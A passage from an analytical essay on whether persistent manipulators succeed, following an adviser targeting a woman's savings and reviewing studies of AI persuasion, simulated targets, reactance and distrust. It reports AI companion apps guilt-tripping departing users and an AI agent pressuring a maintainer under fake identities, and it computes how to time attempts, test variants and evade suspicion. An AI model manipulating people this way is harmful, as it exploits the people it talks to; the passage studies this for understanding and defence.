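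Correlations also can't show whether anybody is immune. In the population where half of people resist everything, the correlation between yielding to one lever and yielding to another is about 0.05. A population with no immune people, whose susceptibility follows a bell curve, can have the same correlation and the same 5% average rate of yielding. A persuader with twenty levers would do only slightly better there, succeeding 51% of the time instead of 44%. With a thousand levers, he would succeed about 99% of the time there, but only 50% of the time in the half-resistant population.

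To tell these populations apart, researchers would have to try many different levers on the same people and see whether the share who had resisted every one so far stopped falling. But people who had already noticed three attempts to manipulate them might be on guard for the fourth, and so look more resistant than they were at the start. As Smith and colleagues point out, researchers also have to avoid doing participants lasting harm, so they can't use the most damaging levers or let anyone lose their savings.

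Neither the questionnaires nor the bias tests account for the fact that all of the adviser's levers come from him. Her distrust of him can make them all fail together, even if her weaknesses for praise, deadlines and charts are unrelated. A single persuader's levers could therefore be much more closely correlated than the biases in these studies, and he might have far fewer than ten separate chances. He could regain some of those chances by making the levers seem to come from different sources. If the praise came from a new friend at her book club, the deadline from the fund and the charts from a financial website, her distrust of the adviser would no longer protect her from all three.

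## How cheaply can variants be tested, and how much does testing gain?

In most of the calculations so far, a message's chance of working was fixed. The adviser can raise that chance by writing several variants, testing them and sending Ruth only the best, since one false deadline may work much better than another.

He could test them on Ruth herself, on other people, or on simulated people, which are language models instructed to play someone with particular beliefs and worries. Testing on Ruth tells him the most about her, but it is the only kind of test that can make her suspicious. To compare twenty messages on her, he would have to send all twenty. If nineteen failed and each failure had a 10% chance of ending contact, he would have only a 14% chance of still being in touch with her.

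Testing on strangers requires many people, however. Suppose one variant persuades 2% of people to transfer money and another persuades 3%. The adviser would have to send each variant to about 3,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which he can't do if he has fifty clients. A company whose chatbot talks to a million customers could test a hundred variants this way and use the most successful one on the remaining 620,000.

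Companies can also use signals that arrive sooner than sales. Jones and Bergen's 2024 review of research on persuasion by language models, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, mentions clicks, the sentiment of users' replies and whether users agree during a conversation. These are cheaper to collect, but a message that gets Ruth to click may not get her to transfer £40,000.

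### The best of many variants

Suppose that the average variant of a message would raise Ruth's opinion of the fund by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The variants' effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ, of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them would move her by between 3 and 7 points. If the adviser writes m variants and a perfect test picks out the best, its expected effect is

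5 + σ × E(m),

where E(m) is the expected value of the largest of m random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(m) is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. It grows roughly as √(2 ln m), which is very slow.

Real tests predict a variant's effect on Ruth imperfectly. If the correlation between test result and effect is ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by ρ, and the formula becomes 5 + ρ × σ × E(m).

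| Variants tested | Perfect test | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 points | 6.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 7.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 8.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 6.9 points |

Testing a million variants with a correlation of 0.2 gains less than testing a hundred with a correlation of 0.5. So an attacker who can generate endless variants for free may still gain little unless he can judge them well.

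A poor test also makes the winning variant look better than it is. If test scores vary as much as real effects do, the best of 100 variants will score about 10 points, whatever the correlation between scores and effects. With a correlation of 0.2, that variant will move Ruth by only 6 points.

### How much real messages differ

The gain also depends on σ, and some of the best evidence on the size of σ comes from political advertising. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or a public service announcement, for example about smoking, and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes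 every experiment that met the criteria, so the results aren't skewed by campaigns publishing only their successes.

Measured effects vary partly by chance, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much the true effects varied. The last column applies the formula to their estimates.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Expected best of 100, with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
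| 2018 | 2.27 points | 1.42 points | 5.8 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 points | 0.47 points | 2.4 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 points | 0.34 points | 1.7 points |

The best advertisement in a hundred would be at least twice as persuasive as the average one, but in the presidential race that would add less than one point. Website designs also seem to differ little in their effects. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website design experiments in which the average effect was almost exactly zero. Relative to the spread of people's responses, the effects had a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with at most about 0.03 for the advertisements.

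Small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose that answers from people who saw the same message have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). Each variant would then need about 430 viewers for the test results to correlate at 0.9 with the true average effects if the standard deviation of those effects across variants (σ) is 2 points, and nearly 15,000 if it is 0.34. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assume, that is about $1,100 or $37,000 per variant. They also assume that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make. A language model could write text messages for almost nothing, so the adviser would avoid most of the production cost but still have to pay for human participants.

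Testing can still be a good investment for someone who will use the winning variant many times. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, campaigns do best when they spend 10–13% of their media budget on testing. Without testing, a campaign with $1 million would gain about 5,000 votes and one with $5 million about 25,000. Testing adds 1,581 votes (32%) for the smaller campaign and 15,197 (61%) for the larger. It is a worse investment for the adviser, who wants only one transfer from one woman.

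Theory could not reliably replace testing. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as an advertisement's tone, messenger and emotional appeal predicted its effect, and found that the predictive features differed from one election to another. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, their main set of features explained between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice. Attackers therefore have to keep testing, and it is also harder to teach Ruth which features of a message to watch for.

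The simulations assume that the advertisements that do best in surveys also do best in real campaigns, in the same proportions. As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has tested this. According to the correction notice, an advertisement's effect in the field is roughly a hundredth of its effect in a survey, so the relative effects of different advertisements could change too. Campaigns can take some reassurance from a reanalysis of other experiments, in which policy advertisements that did better in one test also tended to do better six months later.

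### Does it help to know the target?

Ruth may react to messages differently from other people, so even a perfect test on others may only partly predict how messages affect her. Suppose a message's effect on her is its average effect on people in general plus a separate personal part. If the average effect accounts for 25% of the variation in how strongly different messages affect Ruth, the results of a perfect test on other people have a correlation of 0.5 with the effects on her. If it accounts for only 4%, the correlation is 0.2.

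Microtargeting tries to predict some of the personal part of people's responses by sending different messages to different kinds of people. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) found that its benefits varied substantially between the two main policies studied and were smaller in a second experiment. Choosing messages by one attribute worked as well as choosing them by several. MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, gives ideology, age and moral values as examples of these attributes.

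AI persuaders have gained little from knowing their targets either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. Some models received the person's starting opinion and written reasons for it. Others also received nine details about the person, including age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, this information increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than one point.

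This may mean that people mostly react alike, in which case the adviser could learn nearly everything he needs from tests on strangers. Or it may mean that they react differently for reasons that such details don't reveal, in which case he would learn little about Ruth from those tests. Either way, he gains little by finding out her age and politics.

### What optimising an AI persuader gains

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested choosing the best of several variants. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which scored possible replies by predicting how far each would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

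The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive. Conversations moved opinions by roughly 9 points on average, relative to a control group.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 12 replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |
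| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Choosing between replies raised the effect of a small open-source model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading models gained less because their replies were more alike. That fits the formula, in which the gain shrinks with σ however many replies the program compares. They note that their method compared only replies written under the same instructions, so a wider search might have gained more.

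They then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, about 70% more than the 9.4 points for the average condition. The difference is a useful measure of how much persuasion could be gained by combining everything in the study.

Most of the successful changes made the models give more information. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22 checkable claims, compared with fewer than 6 overall, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

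### Experts against a slower AI

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders. The debaters among them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The study analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader argued for one of ten British policies.

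| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Members of the public chosen by a tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The tournament also tested variants, but they were people rather than messages. It put 1,154 people through four rounds of persuasion and invited roughly the best tenth back. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual persuaders within a group differ with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. If so, even identifying the best tenth perfectly would have gained only about 1.2 points. The winners did 2.5 points better than randomly chosen people, but they were also better paid and had held about 13 practice conversations each, which may explain some of the difference.

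Forty-three of the debaters received coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made over 50% more checkable claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI normally replied in less than a second, with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. So the AI's advantage in these conversations appeared to come from giving people more to read, rather than from better arguments or a technique the experts lacked.

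Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular listener finds convincing. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the third is right, a long list is a way of testing arguments on the target without making the failures obvious. Suppose the adviser sends Ruth a message with ten reasons to choose the fund. Even if nine don't persuade her, she may find the message helpful and not notice the failed attempts.

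### A hidden flaw or a better argument?

The gains in both studies look like general improvements in persuasion. The changes added a few points each, and the most successful ones involved facts and evidence. The obvious sign of a hidden flaw in human judgement would have been a jump, such as one odd sentence that changed almost everyone's mind. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over humans appeared on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

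This is weaker evidence against rare flaws. Suppose one reply in a thousand contained a powerful trick. A search through 20 replies would have only a 2% chance of including it, and a reward model trained without examples of the trick working might not choose it. The best-of-m formula would also describe such a search poorly, because it assumes a bell curve. Going from 100 variants to 10,000 adds only 2.7 points in the example with a perfect test, but it raises the chance of including a one-in-a-thousand trick from about 10% to nearly 100%.

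Averages can also hide a flaw that only a few people have. If a message moved one person in 200 by 60 points and had no effect on the rest, that person might lose their savings, but the average would rise by only 0.3 points, well within the margins of error of the 2026 comparisons.

A general improvement helps a persistent persuader too. If testing raised the success rate of each of the adviser's twenty independent levers by half, from 5% to 7.5%, his chance of at least one success would rise from 64% to 79%. With untested messages, he would need about thirty independent levers to do as well. The experiments measured opinions about policy, not transfers of money, so they don't show that testing would raise his success rate by this much.

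### Practising on simulated people

Attackers can also practise on a model of a person before approaching a real one. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple laboratory games, trained an adversary to steer that network, and then used the adversary on real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options while the adversary controlled which choices earned a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options, but people still chose its target option about 70% of the time.

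This comes closer to exploiting a hidden flaw than the conversations about policy do. The adversary gave people no arguments and influenced them through the way they learn from rewards. But it controlled every reward in the game, and Ruth's adviser has no such control over her life.

Researchers now use language models to play the target in whole practice conversations. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model to persuade simulated people in areas such as healthcare, financial advice and personal relationships. Each simulated person had a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure.

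The training method depended on questioning a simulated person who would not remember the questions. Nobody can do this to Ruth, who would remember if the adviser kept asking whether she was warming to the fund. After each exchange, the program made a temporary copy of the conversation and used it to ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, including whether they had become more open to the proposal. It measured how likely the model was to answer yes, then deleted the copy. The persuader received one reward for moving these answers towards yes and another that depended mainly on whether the person finally agreed.

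After roughly 3,800 practice conversations, none of them with a person, the model won full agreement in 52.5% of test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best of five untrained models. It used fairly ordinary sales techniques. It began about 80% of conversations with open questions about the other party's concerns, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment.

A signal that is easy to collect can mislead, as one version of the training shows. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the persuader only for improving the answers to the three questions, it won full agreement just 19.2% of the time. The simulated people became more receptive, but the reward did little to train the persuader to get them to commit.

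It is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to people, because Liu and colleagues tested the persuader only on language models. Even among those, the trained persuader succeeded 45% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the person and 75% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna did. Liu and colleagues also wrote some of the psychology into the simulation themselves, such as a rule that a simulated person becomes permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader has repeated more than twice without progress. A persuader trained on that rule learns to deal with it whether or not Ruth follows it.

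Simulations may predict groups better than individuals. Jones and Bergen cite research in which language models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. The reward model in the 2025 experiments also partly simulated a listener, and the replies selected with it were more persuasive on average to real people. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the reward model personal information about the listener hardly helped.

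The two kinds of accuracy multiply if the simulation's errors are unrelated to how Ruth differs from the average person. For example, if its predictions correlate at 0.8 with a message's average effect, and that average correlates at 0.5 with the effect on Ruth, then its predictions correlate at 0.4 with the effect on her. In the earlier example, the variant that the simulation ranked highest out of 100 would then move her by 7 points, compared with 5 for an untested message and 10 for the best possible choice. A simulation built from years of Ruth's own emails might do better, but none of these studies tested one.

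## Does a failed attempt put the target on guard?

The adviser would rather test his messages on strangers, because a bad one might make Ruth suspicious. Whether it does depends on why it fails. Suppose he writes that the fund closes on Friday, and she doesn't invest by then. She may have considered the offer and decided against it, recognised the deadline as a trick, or skimmed the email and noticed nothing.

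A failed attempt puts Ruth on guard against the adviser only if she recognises it as manipulation. If she just disagrees with what he says, her opinion of the fund changes, but she is no warier of his next message than she was of the last.

Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, group people's reasons for resisting into three: a threat to their freedom, reluctance to change, and concern about deception. They propose that people who worry about deception mostly contest the message, while people who are reluctant to change mostly defend their existing view. Any of the three motives can make people avoid the message altogether. So Ruth could stop opening the adviser's emails without thinking him dishonest. Her silence would look the same to him whether or not she suspected him, and it is counted the same way in the success-or-exit formula.

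A message should make her more suspicious only if a dishonest adviser is more likely than an honest one to send it. Whether it persuaded her does not matter. Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that he is dishonest, and a dishonest adviser is three times as likely as an honest one to send an email about a Friday deadline. One such email should raise her estimate to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. If honest and dishonest advisers are equally likely to send a message, a hundred such messages should leave her estimate at 10%.

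### Recognising a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about it. They used the term "persuasion knowledge" for the beliefs people develop over a lifetime about what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. When people recognise a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, Ruth takes an adviser's compliment as a kind remark until he mentions his commission, and then she sees it as a sales technique.

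People can cope with a tactic without refusing the offer. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* explains that the model assumes people try to keep a sound opinion of what they are offered. Ruth could recognise the compliment as a tactic and still conclude that the fund is good.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on labels that disclose the sponsor of advertising that looks like an ordinary article or post. The labels increased resistance and lowered people's opinions of the brand and the source. Recognising that something was an advertisement made people remember the brand better but did not change their opinion of it. Their opinion changed when they understood that someone was trying to persuade them. Ruth may therefore know that the adviser's newsletter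 is marketing and still read it as trustingly as before.

In those studies a label supplied the warning, but the adviser won't label his own emails. Without a label, people differ in how readily they notice a tactic. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a wider meta-analysis, notes that most studies found persuasion knowledge made people cope more actively and judge marketers less favourably, but that the findings varied considerably. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* offers one explanation. It compared people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups judged brands differently when the manipulation was hinted at but not obvious, as a competent manipulator's is likely to be. They judged brands alike when it was obvious or when nothing hinted at it. Prompting the gain-seekers to be suspicious made them react like the loss-avoiders. The adviser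 may therefore do better to get Ruth thinking about the cruise she could afford than about the savings she could lose.

Most shoppers know that flattery is a sales tactic. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007), a Florida State University news article, describes an experiment by the marketing researcher Peter Darke and colleagues in which 102 people bought sunglasses from a kiosk. Clerks flattered some customers before the purchase and others after it, and only chatted with the rest. The customers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was. Darke concluded that people assume the worst about flattery even when the clerk has no obvious motive for it. Earlier research had found that customers were suspicious in this way only if they had enough spare attention to think about the clerk's motives. If Ruth reads the adviser's praise while cooking dinner, she may not think about the motive behind it.

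### Pushing too hard

A message can also put people off without making them suspect a lie. Reactance is the anger and urge to argue that people feel when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose. They may restore that freedom by ignoring the message or doing the opposite of what it demands. An email telling Ruth "You must move your savings by Friday" could provoke reactance even if every figure in it were true.

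*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 33 studies. Language that threatened people's freedom raised reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and was also correlated with anger (0.21) and negative thoughts (0.17). People who were angrier or had more negative thoughts were less persuaded (correlations of −0.23 and −0.18, respectively). Whether a message stressed gains or losses made no significant difference.

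These effects are small, and their combined effect is smaller. If forceful language reduced persuasion only by making people angry, its correlation with persuasion would be about 0.21 × −0.23, or −0.05. With a correlation of that size, a gentle message might persuade 52.5% of people and a forceful one 47.5%. Negative thoughts would widen the gap somewhat. The −0.23 correlation between anger and persuasion may also overstate the effect of anger, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be angry with it.

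Research on health advice has found similar results. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies with 10,658 participants. The studies' findings generally agreed with the theory but varied widely. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that reactance was consistently but rather weakly associated with less persuasion. Forceful messages typically used phrases such as "must" and "have to", while gentle ones used "could" and "consider". Adding more forceful features did not predict a stronger reaction. Petrova also relays the researchers' suggestion that repeated bossy messages could build a general resistance to advice. If so, a failed demand would hurt the adviser's chances of persuading someone more than its own small effect suggests. The adviser can avoid much of that harm by adding that the choice is entirely the listener's.

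### What resisting does to confidence

Ruth could also come out of a failed attempt surer of her opinion. In experiments in the early 2000s, social psychologists gave people messages that argued against their views. Those who resisted often became more certain of their views, and the extra certainty affected how well they resisted later messages. But they gained certainty only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the message was strong. People became more certain after resisting an expert but not after resisting someone with little expertise, and this effect appeared mainly among those who had thought carefully about what they read.

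So the result depends partly on how people see their own resistance. Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023), in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, call this a metacognitive account because it concerns people's thoughts about their own thoughts. They distinguish counterarguing (attacking the message) from bolstering (supporting one's own view). In two experiments, they gave participants false feedback about which strategy they had used, to separate what participants had done from what they believed they had done.

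In other experiments, people who resisted a message but thought they had done it badly became less sure of their views and more open to the next attack. Suppose the adviser shows Ruth a chart of inflation reducing the value of her savings, and she can only say that she doesn't like the idea. She has kept her money, but she may spend the evening thinking that he had the better argument, which would make his next message more likely to work.

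She could benefit from Scott Alexander's rule that being unable to refute an argument is not enough reason to act on it. Someone who follows the rule has no reason to be ashamed of refusing without a rebuttal.

### Failures that cost nothing, or help

If people reacted to unwelcome arguments by moving further the other way, a failed attempt would leave a persuader worse off than not trying. Political scientists call this a backfire effect and have had trouble finding it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 people corrections of politicians' false claims on 52 issues. None of the corrections reliably made people more convinced of the false claim. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments where people read evidence about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty, even among people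 whose existing views the evidence contradicted.

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, supports this indirectly. Corrections reduced the effect of misinformation by more than one standard deviation on average. Some of the misinformation survived, especially when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it, but that doesn't mean the correction strengthened it.

A failed argument for the fund is therefore unlikely to turn Ruth against funds. It could still make her trust the adviser less, but these experiments were not designed to measure that. The experiments also gave people accurate information, usually only once. Someone facing a persistent manipulator might believe each accurate figure he sends but wonder more each week why he keeps sending them.

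Sometimes a refusal helps the persuader. In the door-in-the-face technique, he makes a large request that he expects the target to refuse, then retreats to a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1975 by stopping students on a university campus. They asked some of them to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. All of these students refused, but half agreed when they were then asked to help take a group of young offenders to the zoo for a day. Of the students who heard only the zoo request, 17% agreed.

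A second experiment tested why this worked. When the same person made both requests, 56% of students agreed to the second, smaller request, but only 11% did when a different person made it. Cialdini and colleagues argued that people feel they should return a concession, and a new person making a smaller request hasn't conceded anything.

Each group contained only about 20 students, and later reviews found a much smaller average effect. The effect was strongest when the same person made both requests with little delay and for a good cause. A fund that pays the adviser a commission is not a good cause, but even a modest effect would help him. If Ruth had a 5% chance of agreeing to each request, he would have a 9.75% chance of getting something from the two. If refusing to move £40,000 made her 10% likely to agree to move £4,000, his chance would be 14.5%.

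### An adviser who is always wrong

Most of these studies tested a single message or a pair of requests. Jones and colleagues followed people through five conversations with the same AI adviser and varied how often it had been wrong.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions with two possible answers each and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Each student had been very confident, rightly or wrongly, about the first four questions and unsure about the fifth. GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer on all four of the first questions for some students, on two for others, and on none for the rest. After each conversation, the program showed the student the correct answer. On the fifth question, GPT-4.5 always disagreed with the student, so it argued for the correct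 answer about half the time.

Students learned from the feedback. When the always-wrong adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth. These figures are rough because the adviser disagreed with each student on only two of the first four questions, so each percentage is based on about 18 students.

On the fifth question, the same adviser succeeded 61% of the time, even though trust had not recovered. Students' average confidence in their own answers was 21% on that question, compared with 91% on the first four. People who are that unsure might switch at random, and Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would do so. The adviser's success rate was clearly higher than that, despite four proven errors.

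The second experiment, with 128 students, repeated the first without feedback. The third, with 420, assigned feedback at random and made the final question much harder for the adviser. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer to the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Half the groups in this experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often the adviser won in conversation on the final question.

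| Experiment | Feedback on earlier answers | Student's confidence on the final question | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Low | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Low | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | High | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | High | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a bad record reduced the adviser's influence by 34 percentage points in the first experiment and 46 in the third, but it caused no measurable drop without feedback. The ten-point difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so it is not evidence that people prefer an adviser who is wrong. Resistance was strongest when students had feedback and were confident in their own answer. The adviser's influence in that case was 21%, which was not clearly above the roughly 3% that Jones and colleagues expected by chance.

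Students who got no feedback were still harder to persuade of wrong answers than of right ones. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded those who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Many students rejected a false claim without becoming warier of the next claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable.

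A target can disagree with a claim without recognising it as manipulation. Ruth may dismiss the adviser's claim that banks are about to fail, then his claim that pensions are finished, and still trust what he tells her about the fund because she doesn't hold the earlier claims against him. The fund's quarterly statement could change that if it contradicts him, but she won't receive anything similar that settles his claim about banks.

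Feedback taught students that the adviser was wrong but not why. In the first experiment, they rated how often the always-wrong adviser had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, close to the truth. They rated the possibility of honest mistakes at 5.7 and the possibility that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. Four wrong answers fit both explanations about equally well, so the students had little basis for choosing between them. The distinction matters for Ruth because an incompetent adviser's mistakes should sometimes cost him money, while a dishonest one's will keep favouring his fund.

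Students gave the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 when asked whether they would follow its advice in real life, but they then followed it 61% of the time. So suspicion doesn't always work as a layer of defence.

A fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave participants feedback throughout. When the advisers were right only half the time, the AI's success rate on questions where it disagreed with people fell from 74% on the first to 55% on the last, while the human advisers' rate fell from 50% to 45%. A perfect record raised the AI's final success rate to 90%, but the human advisers' only to 51%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and that people lose it when they see failures, rather than building it up from successes. An AI persuader may therefore start from a better position than a human one but lose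 more from a visible mistake.

Across the four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion. After allowing for the other tactics in the same conversation, the odds that the AI would persuade someone were 1.8 times as high when it flattered them. The shoppers in the sunglasses experiment were dealing with a clerk whose job was to sell, whereas the students advised by the AI had no particular reason to think it wanted anything, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The finding is only a correlation, and the AI may have flattered people who had already begun to agree. However, flattery in the AI's first message was associated with even higher odds of success, which makes that explanation less likely.

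The students had all five conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for correct answers. The instructions had already told them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Without feedback, that general warning did not make them treat a bad adviser differently from a good one.

### Annoyed but still there

Even people who recognise manipulation and resent it may do what the manipulator wants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, examines AI companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. When users said goodbye, popular apps answered more than a third of the time with an emotionally manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

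In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some wrote back to object. The replies also made people feel manipulated and left them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for clingy or coercive replies.

These attempts worked if the company wanted five more minutes of conversation, but they may have backfired if it wanted a long-term customer. Reporting an intention to leave is also easier than leaving. For Ruth, replying indignantly to the adviser is a poor way to resist, because it keeps the conversation going and shows him which remark provoked her.

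### Lever, speaker or everyone

Failing to persuade people does not seem to trigger their suspicion. In these experiments, people became wary when they saw a motive, felt pushed, or learned from someone else that the speaker had been wrong. How much that wariness protects them depends on what they are wary of.

Targets are least protected when they become suspicious of only one tactic. An article on a London School of Economics blog describes experiments in which people who learned to spot one deceptive advertising tactic became better at noticing it but overlooked a second one in the same advertisement. People who had learned to be sceptical of advertising in general noticed both. If Ruth catches the adviser inventing a deadline and concludes that she must watch out for deadlines, she may check his next email for dates and miss the forged endorsement.

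The students who received feedback directed their distrust at the speaker. This distrust carried over from questions about physics to questions about probability, so it worked as a common defence, though an imperfect one. However, the students may simply have learned that this source's answers were usually wrong, without judging the speaker's character. In the third experiment, a bad record also made one-line hints less effective. Among students who received feedback, the hint on the final question won them over 25% of the time when earlier hints had always been right, and 6% of the time when earlier hints had always been wrong.

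Distrust can spread further. Darke and Ritchie (2007) found that people deceived by one advertisement also responded worse to later advertisements from other companies, even those with better products. The effect extended to other regions, kinds of product and types of claim. Darke and Ritchie attribute it to defensive stereotyping, in which one deception brings to mind everything people dislike about marketing. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found in *Great expectations and broken promises* that a product that failed to live up to expectations could produce distrust of unrelated products and companies.

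If distrust spreads in this way, a clumsy fraudster who wrote to Ruth last month may have protected her from the adviser. She will also be less likely to trust an honest pensions expert who writes next month.

How far distrust spreads matters most when a persuader can change his name. Suppose that each of the adviser's messages has a 5% chance of working, and each failure has a 10% chance of making Ruth cut him off. His chance of eventually succeeding is then 34%. If she distrusts only the name he used, and he can start again under two more, his chance rises to 72%. If she distrusts anyone who writes to her about money, the extra names gain him nothing. But distrust of marketers may not extend to a new friend from the book club, because a friend does not bring that stereotype to mind. Fake identities don't always work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an open-source software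 maintainer who resisted pressure from an AI agent that used them.

### How quickly suspicion fades

Ray reports that participants in Darke and Ritchie's study were still more negative about new advertisements 24 hours after the original deception. That is long enough to protect Ruth from a second email the next morning. Anger at a pushy message may fade sooner, but a belief that the adviser is a liar could last for years, if she remembers it when she next sees his name.

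How quickly the target's suspicion fades affects how often the adviser should write to her. Suppose that a failed message cuts the next one's chance of success from 5% to 1%, and that this loss halves every week. If he sends twelve messages on consecutive days, the chance that at least one works is 18%. If he sends them four weeks apart, the chance is 44%, because her suspicion has almost gone by the time each new message arrives. If her suspicion never faded, the chance would be 15% at either spacing.

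A human adviser who waits between attempts loses nearly a year. A company whose chatbot talks to a million customers can space out its attempts on each of them and still make thousands of attempts every day. It can also keep a complete record of what it said to Ruth in March, while she may remember only that somebody once annoyed her about a fund.

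## Is one successful manipulation enough?

The last premise in the argument for the manipulator was that one success is decisive. Whether that is true depends on what the manipulator changes. The adviser might make Ruth think well of the fund for only an evening. He might give her a lasting belief, such as that inflation will ruin savers. He might get her to transfer the money, which is irreversible if nobody can recover it. Or he might change whom she trusts, so that she takes her questions about money to him instead of to her bank or her sister.

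A momentary change in the target helps the manipulator only if she acts before it fades. A lasting belief gives him more time, but she may never act on it, and she may come across a correction. In both cases he still has to get past her remaining layers of defence, such as checking and delay. Once she has done something irreversible, such as sending money she can't recover, no layers remain, and changing her mind the next morning won't help.

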